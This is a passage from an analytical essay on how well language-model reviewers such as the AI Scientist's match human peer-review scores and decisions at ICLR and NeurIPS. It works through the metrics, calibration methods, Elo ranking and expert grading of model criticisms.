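2. A prompt gives GPT-4o the text and the NeurIPS review guidelines. It asks for strengths, weaknesses, a preliminary decision, and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, confidence and the paper overall.
3. The prompt also includes one example review, taken from ICLR 2022's guidelines.
4. GPT-4o rereads its own review and corrects it, in five rounds of what the field calls self-reflection.
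5. The system generates five reviews of the paper.
6. GPT-4o, with instructions to act as an area chair, merges the five into a meta-review.
7. The system accepts the paper if the overall score reaches a threshold, which replaces the preliminary decision.

Each review cost $0.25 to $0.50. On 500 papers from ICLR 2022, self-reflection and the example review each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Merging five reviews did not noticeably improve accuracy, but it can reduce variation between runs.

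The ablations are weak evidence that either component helps. A difference of two percentage points on 500 papers is ten papers, and the margins of error are three or four points either way. Before thresholding, the example review slightly lowered balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a simpler successor:

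| | 2024 reviewer | 2026 reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
| Example reviews in the prompt | One | None |
| Rounds of self-reflection | Five | None |
| Reviews per paper | Five | Five |
| Merging | Model acting as area chair | Model acting as area chair |
| Final decision | Threshold on the overall score | The area-chair model's own decision |

o4-mini is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem at length before answering. With the same basic prompt, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had no threshold to correct its severity in this test, and it rejected 88% of the papers that the conference had accepted. Part of o4-mini's advantage may therefore lie in where it draws the line, not in how well it orders papers.

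Yamada and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a reviewer ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one, whatever the threshold. For all four models in the comparison, however, the reported AUC matches the average of the two classification rates to within rounding. Calculating the AUC from accept-or-reject decisions instead of scores gives this result, so the figures cannot separate ordering from placement.

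The 2026 results also reversed the earlier findings about which components help. Self-reflection, example reviews and a model that could see the figures all failed to bring a consistent gain. Merging five reviews raised balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77, but merging three lowered it to 0.66. The margin of error is about 0.1 either way, so none of these differences is reliable. The chosen design scored 0.69 in the main evaluation on papers from 2017 to 2024. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the best of several noisy results.

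Merging several reviews can only average away what differs between runs. Huang and Zhou had the smaller GPT-4o-mini score ICLR 2025 abstracts three times and found a reliability of 0.417 for a single run. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of five such runs would have a reliability of

5 × 0.417 / (1 + 4 × 0.417) = 2.085 / 2.668 = 0.78.

The five reviews in the AI Scientist come from one model with one prompt, so a kind of flaw the model tends to miss will probably go unmentioned in all five and in the merged review.

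### Fine-tuned reviewers and literature search

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning trains it further, in this case on human reviews. Idahl and Ahmadi did this in *OpenReviewer* (2024), according to Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*. (An unrelated system of the same name, by Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, relies on prompting to write its reviews.)

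The usual training objective is to make the human review as probable as possible, given the paper. For a review consisting of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ log p(wₜ | paper, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The score is part of the text, so the model learns to predict it in the same way. If reviewers give a certain kind of paper scores of 3, 5, 5 and 8, training pushes the model towards probabilities of a quarter for 3, a half for 5 and a quarter for 8. The model therefore learns the human scale without a separate adjustment. A score drawn at random from these probabilities imitates a single reviewer, including the influence of personal opinion, while the probability-weighted average, 5.25, approximates the panel's average score.

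This objective gives no special credit for judging significance. A stock complaint about missing baselines counts as much as an insight of the same length, and is easier to learn because it appears in so many reviews. Fine-tuning may therefore mainly teach the model the conventions of reviewing.

Other reviewers have different training targets. Vats and colleagues describe Remor, which learns by trial and error to write reviews that earn a high reward based on human preferences. CycleReviewer is best known for supplying scores that help train a paper-writing model. One judge is trained on later citations instead of reviews. DeepReviewer 2.0 adds an output check and releases a claim only if it can trace it to a specific place in the manuscript.

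A reviewer that reads only the submission has to judge novelty from what the model learned in training, and the 2026 AI Scientist reviewer still works this way. Vats and colleagues built a reviewer that first identifies the submission's contributions, method and evaluation, then searches an index of about a million papers for related work beyond the cited references. It looks for direct competitors, other approaches to the same problem, recent methods on the same benchmarks and work that builds on similar baselines. It then assesses novelty, experiments and broader impact, and finally checks its factual statements against the manuscript and the retrieved papers. Stanford's agentic reviewer, by Jiang and Ng, also combines literature retrieval with several cooperating models or roles.

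Search can help a model judge a paper's contribution by finding earlier work that already reported the same result. It can also give the model an unfair advantage in tests on old papers. Unless the search is limited to work available by the submission date, it may return later papers that cite or build on the submission, which no human reviewer could have seen.

### Scoring papers against one another

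A model that gives nearly every paper a 7 may still be able to tell which of two papers is better. Huang and Zhou tested several ways of using such comparisons, mostly with GPT-4o-mini and mostly from titles and abstracts. Newer models that read the full text may behave differently.

The smallest change is to score papers in groups. The model sees five papers in one prompt and scores each from 1 to 10, with the others as context. The composition of the groups matters, since an earlier arrangement that sorted papers by score before grouping them worked less well. A paper's position in the prompt affected its score even after the researchers shuffled the papers.

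In pairwise comparison, the model sees two papers and chooses the better one. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many such choices into a ranking. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's new rating is

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Huang and Zhou used K = 32. If both papers start at 1500, each has an expected result of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1516, while the loser drops to 1484. An unsurprising win counts for less. A paper rated 1600 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1400, so it gains only about 8 points by winning. If the lower-rated paper wins, it gains about 24.

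Each paper took part in ten comparisons on average. Huang and Zhou also tried a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records in each round. It took eight rounds for 232 papers.

Elo ratings depend slightly on the order of the comparisons. Suppose three papers start at 1500, A beats B, and B beats C. B finishes at 1500.7 if it loses first and at 1499.3 if it wins first. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the ratings at once. Tyser and colleagues used it to rank reviewers based on people's preferences between their reviews. Neither method can repair inconsistent choices. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of ratings can represent all three choices.

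To convert Elo ratings back to the review scale, Huang and Zhou gave the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest-rated a 10, and spaced the others in between according to their ratings. This spreads the scores out even if every paper in the batch is poor, so the wide spread is partly a product of the conversion. Comparing papers also leaves undefined what makes one better than another. Once they corrected the acceptance thresholds, direct scoring agreed with the human scores better than Elo did, with about a quarter as many calls to the model.

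### What "calibration" means

Researchers use the word "calibration" for several different adjustments. The simplest is to move the acceptance threshold. Lu and colleagues' error rates show why GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed different ones. The last column follows from those error rates and is approximate:

| Model | Rule for accepting | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Share of all papers it accepted |
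|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | Its own decision | 4% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, one example | Score of 6 or more | 31% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Its own decision | 95% | 0% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Score of 8 or more | 20% | 61% | 27% |

The conference had accepted about 40% of these papers. GPT-4o's own decisions were far too strict, but a score threshold of 6 brought its acceptance rate close to the conference's. Claude accepted nearly every paper and gave such high scores that Lu and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 8. They attributed the high scores to a persistent bias towards optimism. The difference seems to come from the models rather than this one test, because it also appeared in the 2026 comparison, which used no thresholds. There, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most of the rejected papers and GPT-4o rejected most of the accepted ones.

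Lu and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of papers to choose the thresholds. The threshold of 6 has an independent justification, because the NeurIPS guidelines call that score a weak accept and it is roughly the average score of accepted papers. They seem to have chosen the threshold of 8 after seeing how Claude scored the test papers.

This probably inflates the results only slightly. A margin of ±0.04 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.02. Picking the best of three equally good thresholds with independent errors would overstate balanced accuracy by about 0.85 standard errors, or less than two percentage points. Thresholds tried on the same papers have correlated errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller. The 2026 reviewer has a cleaner test, since its design choices appear to rest on papers from 2017 to 2024 and the evaluation also includes papers from 2025.

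A more systematic method is to match the human acceptance rate. Of the 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that Huang and Zhou scored, 59.5% had a human mean below 6, but with direct scoring, GPT-4o-mini gave only 0.5% a score below 6. Huang and Zhou then set the model's threshold so that it also rejected 59.5%. This left the order of the papers unchanged but raised Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, from 0.004 to 0.112. The method uses the true rejection rate of the test papers, which a conference would have to estimate in advance, so Huang and Zhou treat it as a diagnosis and not as a procedure for real use. Ties can also prevent an exact match. In their smaller sample, 87 of 232 papers shared the top score, and no threshold can accept some of those and reject the rest.

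Another way to calibrate the model is to show it papers with known scores. For each submission, Huang and Zhou retrieved the three most similar abstracts from a pool of 100 ICLR 2024 papers, each of which had received the same score from all its reviewers. The model then overrated papers by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.1 without the examples. Huang and Zhou mainly blame the choice of examples. None had a score above 8, and the average score of the three examples varied little from one submission to the next, so the examples covered only a small part of the scale.

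Instructions can shift the scores too. Tyser and colleagues give the model the venue's review form, its guidelines for reviewers and area chairs, and statistics from the previous year, partly to counter inflated scores. Even a single sentence can have a large effect. When Yamada and colleagues told o4-mini to accept papers if unsure, it accepted 88% of the papers that the conference had rejected, up from 45%. When they told it to reject if unsure, it accepted only 18% of those papers, but it also rejected 41% of the papers that the conference had accepted, up from 15%.

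They also adapted the prompt to a less selective venue. With its usual instructions for a top conference, the reviewer rejected all three AI-written papers the team had submitted to an ICLR workshop. With instructions for a workshop, it accepted one, which was also the one human reviewers had scored above the acceptance bar. Three papers are too few to validate the new instructions. Unlike a new threshold, new instructions can also change how the model ranks papers.

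The most informative kind of calibration turns each score into a probability of acceptance. Platt scaling does this by fitting a curve to papers with known decisions:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − m))),

where s is the model's score, m is the score at which acceptance is as likely as rejection, and a controls how steeply the probability rises. With a = 1.2 and m = 7, scores of 6, 7 and 8 become probabilities of 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. A lenient model simply gets a higher m. The curve should come from papers outside the test set, and it needs refitting when a conference changes how much it accepts.

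The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are, and lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for an accepted paper and 0 for a rejected one. If the conference accepts the paper with a score of 8 and rejects the other two, the Brier score is (0.053 + 0.25 + 0.053)/3 ≈ 0.12. At a conference that accepts 39% of papers, a program could give every submission a probability of 0.39 without reading any of them. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, since 39% of the papers are accepted, and its Brier score would be 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 0.24.

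## How closely the models match human decisions and scores

The AI Scientist's 2026 reviewer made the same decision as ICLR on 63% of a set of papers from 2025. Rejecting every paper would have matched the conference's decision on 56% of them. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a reviewer is, and most studies also report several other measures.

### The measures, worked through on 100 papers

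ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers on which Yamada and colleagues tested their reviewer. Scaled to 100 papers and rounded, their error rates give these counts:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference accepted | 37 | 7 | 44 |
| Conference rejected | 29 | 27 | 56 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The model accepts 29 of the 56 papers that the conference rejected, a false positive rate of 52%. It rejects 7 of the 44 that the conference accepted, a false negative rate of 16%. The published false negative rate is 17% because it isn't based on counts rounded to whole papers. Overall, the model is more lenient than the conference, accepting 66 papers rather than 44.

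Four common measures follow from the same counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (37 + 27)/100 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | (37/44 + 27/56)/2 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 2 × 37/(66 + 44) | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.64 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) | 0.31 |

F1 combines the share of the model's acceptances that the conference also accepted (37/66) with the share of the conference's acceptances that the model also accepted (37/44). It leaves out the 27 papers that both rejected. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the model accepted 66% of papers at random and the conference accepted 44%, they would still agree on 0.66 × 0.44 + 0.34 × 0.56 = 48% of papers.

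The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one, with ties counted as half. When it is computed from yes-or-no decisions alone, the model's 66 acceptances all tie with one another, and so do its 34 rejections. Of the 44 × 56 = 2,464 pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the model ranks 37 × 27 = 999 correctly and ties on 1,262, so the AUC is (999 + 631)/2,464 = 0.66, the same as the balanced accuracy.

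A rule that ignores the papers gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a kappa of 0, but F1 has no fixed baseline. The conference accepted 44 of the 100 papers, so a rule that accepts all of them gets an F1 of 2 × 44/(100 + 44) = 0.61. This baseline rises with the share of papers the conference accepted.

### The claim of human-level reviewing

Lu and colleagues reported that their 2024 reviewer had an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for people, and called that score "superhuman". Yamada and colleagues reported that the 2026 version had a higher F1 score than people and a comparable balanced accuracy. Sakana AI announced that the reviewer "matches human performance".

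The human figures in both papers come from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with two committees. One committee's decisions serve as the correct answers and the other's as the predictions. Withdrawn papers are left out. The table also shows the F1 score a program would get on each set of papers by accepting all of them.

| Reviewer and papers | Share accepted by the conference | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F1 from accepting everything |
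|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 500 papers from ICLR 2022 | 41% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2017–2024 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2025 | 44% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Second committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The "superhuman" F1 of 2024 is thus no better than the F1 from accepting every paper. The 41% share of accepted papers comes from the published accuracy of always rejecting, 0.59. The models' error rates in the same table fit a share nearer 37%, which would lower the F1 from accepting everything to 0.54. The reviewer's 0.57 ± 0.05 doesn't clearly beat that lower figure either. The 2026 reviewer does beat accepting every paper on both sets of papers, although its accuracy on the older papers is the same as that of always rejecting.

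Comparing F1 across conferences is misleading because NeurIPS accepted a much smaller share of papers. Suppose each committee's scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 26% of papers. The two committees' scores would then have to correlate at about 0.5 to produce the overlap seen in 2021. If the committees kept that correlation but accepted 44% of papers, their F1 would rise from 0.49 to about 0.63 with no improvement in judgement, while their balanced accuracy would rise only from 0.66 to 0.67. On this estimate, the o4-mini reviewer does roughly as well as a second committee would.

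Huang's simulations of ICLR in *The Review Lottery* suggest a harder standard, with two committees disagreeing on 20 to 25% of decided papers. The o4-mini reviewer disagreed with the conference on 37%. If both committees accept 44% of papers, disagreement of 20 to 25% means a balanced accuracy of 0.75 to 0.80. The simulations probably understate human disagreement, so a second ICLR committee would most likely score between the two estimates, somewhat above the model.

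Both papers measure the model against a whole committee, and neither compares its decisions with those of one person reading the same submission. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is inexact because the submissions differ, but defend it as the only one possible.

As with the 2026 models, each AUC that Lu and colleagues report for a model equals that model's balanced accuracy, so their "human-level AUC" adds no evidence beyond the balanced accuracy.

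The 2026 benchmark tests decisions, not scores, though Sakana AI also says its results suggest that the reviewer is as reliable as people "at providing review scores". In the 2024 paper, which does compare scores, GPT-4o's score correlated at 0.18 with the average score from a submission's reviewers, while the scores of two individual reviewers of the same submission correlated at 0.14. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model aligns more closely with the average reviewer than individual reviewers do with each other.

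That comparison favours the model, because an average is less noisy than a single score and so easier to correlate with. If two single reviewers correlate at r = 0.14, the expected correlation between one reviewer and the mean of three others is

0.14 × √(3/(1 + 2 × 0.14)) = 0.14 × √(3/1.28) ≈ 0.21.

The human reviewer would do slightly better in an equal comparison. The 0.14 is also oddly low, less than half the 0.33 found in Huang and Zhou's data for ICLR 2025, and the paper does not explain why.

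A language model could also do well by remembering decisions from its training data. To check, Yamada and colleagues compared o4-mini's accuracy on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions it may have seen, with its accuracy on papers from 2025, which came after its training data ended. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66. They conclude that contamination may exist but has at most a minimal effect.

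The margins of error are 0.04 and 0.03, so the fall could be due to chance. If o4-mini had recognised well-known accepted papers in the older set, it should have wrongly rejected fewer accepted papers there, but its false negative rate was 17% in both sets. The whole fall comes from rejected papers. The model accepted 45% of them in the older set and 52% in the newer one. F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67 because the newer set contains more accepted papers.

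### Good ordering with poor placement

A lenient reviewer may still rank papers well. Huang and Zhou separated how the model ranked papers from how high it scored them, running GPT-4o-mini on titles and abstracts from ICLR 2025. They compared direct ratings of single papers with Elo ratings, and counted a paper as accepted if its mean human score was at least 6.

| | Direct rating | Elo | Always reject |
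|---|---|---|---|
| **232 papers spread across the score scale** | | | |
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.422 | 0.410 | – |
| AUC | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.5 |
| Share of below-6 papers that the model also put below 6 | 4.3% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Accuracy, threshold at 6 | 42.2% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| Kappa, threshold at 6 | 0.034 | 0.267 | 0 |
| **All scored submissions** | | | |
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.204 | 0.142 | – |
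| Kappa, threshold at 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0 |
| Kappa, threshold matched to the human rejection rate | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0 |
| Accuracy, matched threshold | 57.7% | 55.6% | 59.5% |

(The correlations for all submissions cover 11,513 papers. The decision measures leave out withdrawn papers, which leaves 8,655.)

The two methods rank the 232 papers about equally well, but at a threshold of 6, direct rating looks useless and Elo looks passable. This is because direct ratings were 2.1 points too high on average and clustered tightly, with 97% between 6 and 8. Their standard deviation was 0.74, compared with 2.16 for the human means.

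One rejected submission proposed to map the history of a scientific field as a cloud of points. All three human reviewers gave it a 1. GPT-4o-mini read the abstract, called the approach novel and the topic "relevant and timely", and gave it a 7. It gave the paper another 7 after seeing three similar papers whose human scores averaged 3.7. When it scored the paper in one prompt with four randomly chosen others, it gave the paper a 5, a 4 and a 5 in three runs.

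Elo's lead over direct rating reverses when each method's threshold is set to match the human rejection rate. Direct rating's kappa on the 232 papers rises to 0.336, while Elo's falls to 0.225. On the full set, direct rating leads by 0.032, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.058. Elo's apparent advantage therefore came from where its threshold was set rather than from how well it ranked the papers.

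In a separate set of runs on the smaller sample, averaging five direct ratings per paper instead of using one raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482. Kappa at the threshold of 6 stayed at about 0.05 because the scores were still inflated.

Neither method is usable for decisions on the full set. Even with matched thresholds, both are less accurate than rejecting every paper. If the recorded ICLR decisions replace the cut-off at 6, direct rating beats rejecting every paper by only 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because a conference can't use a rule that rejects everything, but the kappa of 0.112 is also low.

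The correlation halves on the full set mainly because more of the papers there have similar scores, with about 61% having a mean score from 5 up to 7. The model reaches 44% of the possible correlation on the smaller sample, where Huang and Zhou's noise ceiling is 0.951, and 25% on the full set, where the ceiling is 0.815.

In the ordinary pool, a single human reviewer does much better, with a rank correlation of 0.445 and a kappa of 0.341 against the mean of the others. Five averaged model runs reach 0.482, but on an easier sample, so this does not show that the model has caught up. On that sample, a ceiling of 0.951 implies a reliability of about 0.70 for one reviewer, and so a correlation of about 0.78 with the mean of three others. This estimate is probably a little high, as the ceiling is, but it is far above the model's 0.482.

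These results come from a small 2024 model that saw only titles and abstracts. They don't show what current models can do, and they don't hold for all models of the same generation. With direct rating on the 232 papers, the open model Llama 3.3-70B had a rank correlation of −0.004 and GPT-oss-120B had one of 0.194. GPT-oss-120B did best when it scored papers in groups, at 0.338, and its Elo ranking was almost useless. Newer models still have problems with placement.

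### Current models on ICLR papers

The strongest recent evidence on scores comes from *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tested three language models on 504 papers from ICLR 2026. For each paper, the study held out one human reviewer and compared that reviewer's score and each model's score with the mean score of the remaining reviewers. It measured alignment as 1 minus the average absolute difference, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, higher than the held-out reviewers' 0.835, while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) were lower.

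On ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the reference by about 1.2 points on average, and the human reviewer missed it by about 1.65. But cautious scores near the middle tend to raise alignment. A program that gave every paper the overall average would miss because papers differ in quality, whereas the human misses because of personal opinion. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the program gets higher alignment than the human when opinion varies more than quality, that is, when a single reviewer's reliability is below 0.5. Given ICLR's reliability of about 0.33 and the human's alignment of 0.835, the program's expected alignment is about 0.87, nearly as high as Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

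In *Review Arcade* (2026), the best language model had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper the same score. The correlation between human reviewers was only 0.264, and in the best case the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Review Arcade* also reports that this result does not carry over consistently to realistic conditions, where nobody knows the decisions yet.

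Measures of how well a model ranks papers are more informative, because giving every paper the same score does no better than chance on them. *Style over Substance?* reports an AUC of 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in separating accepted from rejected papers. After Platt scaling, all three models also had better Brier scores than a constant probability, so each model's scores contain some information about the decision.

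Agreement with human scores depends heavily on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) generated reviews of 50 ICLR papers with models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The Pearson correlation between a model's scores and the mean human score was 0.62 for one model and −0.01 for another. With 50 papers, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Even the lower end is close to what a single human reviewer achieves in the ordinary ICLR pool, though the spread of scores in such a small sample may differ from the pool's.

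Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested finer distinctions, using 100 oral, 100 poster and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026. They matched the papers by topic so that a model could not succeed simply by favouring fashionable subjects. After removing any sign of the decision from the PDFs, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each to review every paper once, with the same instructions and no web search.

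| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean of the human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers clearly higher scores than rejected ones. The AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the two groups, can be estimated from the published test statistics at about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human mean. These estimates assume 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated numbers. With the full numbers, the statistics would imply that every model and the human reviewers scored rejected papers higher, which contradicts the medians.

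A model can't reasonably be expected to reach the human 0.92, because area chairs saw the human reviewers' scores when they decided. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) finds that ranking papers by their true mean score gives an AUC of about 0.955 for ICLR 2019 and 2021. It treats this as the practical ceiling, since decisions near the acceptance line are partly idiosyncratic. A second, independent panel would fall well short of that ceiling.

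Scores from these newer models are still inflated and compressed. None of the three models gave a 0 or a 10, although human reviewers gave both. Gemini scored papers in all three categories higher than people did and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. Mean scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from the human means for rejected papers or posters, but were lower for orals. A conference with an acceptance threshold of 6 would therefore get a very different programme using Gemini than using either of the other two, even if all three ranked the papers in the same order.

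Human scores separated orals from posters very clearly, but no model's scores did (adjusted p = 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.376 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Gemini). If orals are the most important papers, the models seem to have failed to recognise importance.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The human scores helped determine which papers became orals, so they had to separate orals from posters to some extent. Each human figure also averages several reviewers' scores, while each model gave a single score in steps of two points, which can easily miss a small difference in quality. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed little better than chance on which papers to highlight, so a new human panel might not have reproduced ICLR's choice of orals either. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez themselves caution that the result does not prove that the models cannot recognise excellence.

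A model can match human judgments closely overall and still fail to identify the best papers. Orals made up only 224 of the 13,718 papers in the collection (1.6%), so a model could treat them all as ordinary posters and lose almost no accuracy or correlation on the full pool. Results on these tests depend mostly on separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

### A predictor that reads only the title and abstract

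Premise 2 of the argument from matching to judgement holds only if a model does better than weak cues alone. Hoepner and colleagues built a baseline that has access to little else but such cues.

Their predictor uses SPECTER2, an existing model that turns scientific text into a list of numbers. They ran each paper's title and abstract through SPECTER2, without retraining it, and trained a small neural network to predict the average review score from the numbers. Because the predictor's input is only the title and abstract, it cannot check a proof or compare the experiments with the claims. Larger networks did worse on later papers because they fitted the training papers too closely.

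On a sample of ICLR 2024 papers, the predictor's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.330 with the mean human score, compared with 0.161 for the AI Scientist's 2024 language-model reviewer. A single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.412 with the mean of the other reviewers' scores. Another language-model reviewer, which picks the better of two papers, agreed with the human scores on 54.8% of ICLR pairs and 55.2% of NeurIPS pairs. Predictors trained for each conference agreed on 58.3% and 58.5%.

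The predictor had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of past scores what each conference tends to reward, while the language models had only their instructions and any reviews in their training data. The result therefore doesn't show that the language models understood less. But their agreement with human scores was too weak to count as evidence of understanding, since the predictor agreed more without seeing the experiments.

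An analysis of which words moved the predictions found that phrases advertising results, such as "a speedup compared to state-of-the-art systems", consistently raised them. PeerRead's much simpler classifier had also relied on the phrase "state of the art" in the abstract. Such phrases partly report real achievements and partly follow a style that reviewers expect.

The predictor also seems to learn patterns specific to each conference. When Hoepner and colleagues trained it on all their venues together, it ordered 50.6% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. When they trained it on ICLR or NeurIPS alone, it ordered 58 to 59% correctly. They suggest that pooling failed because reviewing standards and topics differ too much between venues. If scores mainly reflected a general quality visible in the abstract, pooling should have reduced accuracy less.

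Premise 2 has little support for reviewers of the GPT-4 era. The AI Scientist's first reviewer performed worse than the title-and-abstract predictor, and its F1 was no higher than accepting every paper would give. GPT-4o-mini, reading only abstracts, did no better than rejecting every paper on the full ICLR pool.

Current models are probably better than the predictor, although nobody has tested them on the same papers. If scores are bell-shaped and a conference accepts the top 40% of papers by mean score, the predictor's correlation of 0.330 converts to an AUC of about 0.65, and a single human reviewer's 0.445 to about 0.71. By this rough conversion, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.71, would match the single reviewer, and the three models that reviewed the topic-matched papers, at roughly 0.69 to 0.79, would be near or above that level. The samples come from different years and have different mixes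 of papers, so leads of this size could shrink.

Beating this predictor would not be enough to establish premise 2, because many weak cues lie outside the abstract. A language model that reads the full paper has access to the number of baselines, the ablation tables and the length of the appendix, and a predictor given those cues might do better than 0.65. An abstract also reports the paper's findings, so some of the predictor's success may come from real merit rather than weak cues. A fair test would train one predictor on abstracts and another on a list of countable features, using ICLR scores up to 2025, and run both on the ICLR 2026 papers that the current models have already reviewed.

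## Whether the models give sound reasons and find real errors

Some current models rank ICLR papers about as well as a single human reviewer does, but a model and a person can give a paper the same low score when only one of them has found a real flaw. The models' written reasons are initial evidence about premise 3, the claim that the models' scores depend on what makes research significant.

Researchers judge a model's reasons in three ways. Some match its criticisms with those in human reviews, which treats the human reviews as the standard even though they contain mistakes. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) checked reviews of 40 ICLR papers and found that 15.2% of the stated weaknesses had a false premise and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the questions. Other researchers have experts grade each criticism on its merits, whoever wrote it, which is fairer but slow.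 The third way is to plant a fault in a paper and see whether the review changes. Researchers then know the right answer, provided the change is a fault that a good reviewer would mention.

### Scientists grade individual criticisms

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from the physical, biological and health sciences, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Each paper had published reviews and a pre-review manuscript online, so the models could read the same version as the human reviewers. The team split the reviews into individual criticisms, and the 45 scientists graded 2,960 of them, each working on papers in their own subfield.

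The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They worked as agents that could open the paper's files, run its code and search the web, although the team blocked the publishers' sites. In the prompt, the team asked for at most five criticisms, all of them major and backed by quotations, and warned that experts would check them.

For each criticism, a scientist answered up to three questions:

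1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, how significant is it, from 0 (better left out of the review) through 1 (marginal, such as a typo) to 2 (would meaningfully improve the paper)?
3. If it scored at least 1, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Significance here refers to the criticism rather than the research, so a trivial paper can receive very significant criticisms. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. The human rows use the reviews that the scientists picked as each paper's best and worst. All figures are averages over papers.

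| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of criticism (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human (p = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three scored clearly higher than the worst human.

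The five-criticism limit probably helped the models. Human reviews contained about nine criticisms on average, and a reviewer who adds a list of typos after the main objections lowers their average. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the models, and they average within each paper to offset the different counts. But averaging doesn't remove the advantage of submitting only the most serious criticisms. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 top marks on the combined measure and GPT-5.2 received 259.

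The scientists' overall verdicts were also less favourable to the models. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models' reviews in slightly under a third. They could tell which reviews came from a model, and this may have influenced their verdicts in either direction.

A second scientist also graded the criticisms of 27 papers. The two graders, both specialists in the subfield, agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was (kappa 0.31).

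### What each side missed

Kim and colleagues compared the content of the reviews by counting two criticisms as the same if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 matched the criticisms, and its matches agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set.

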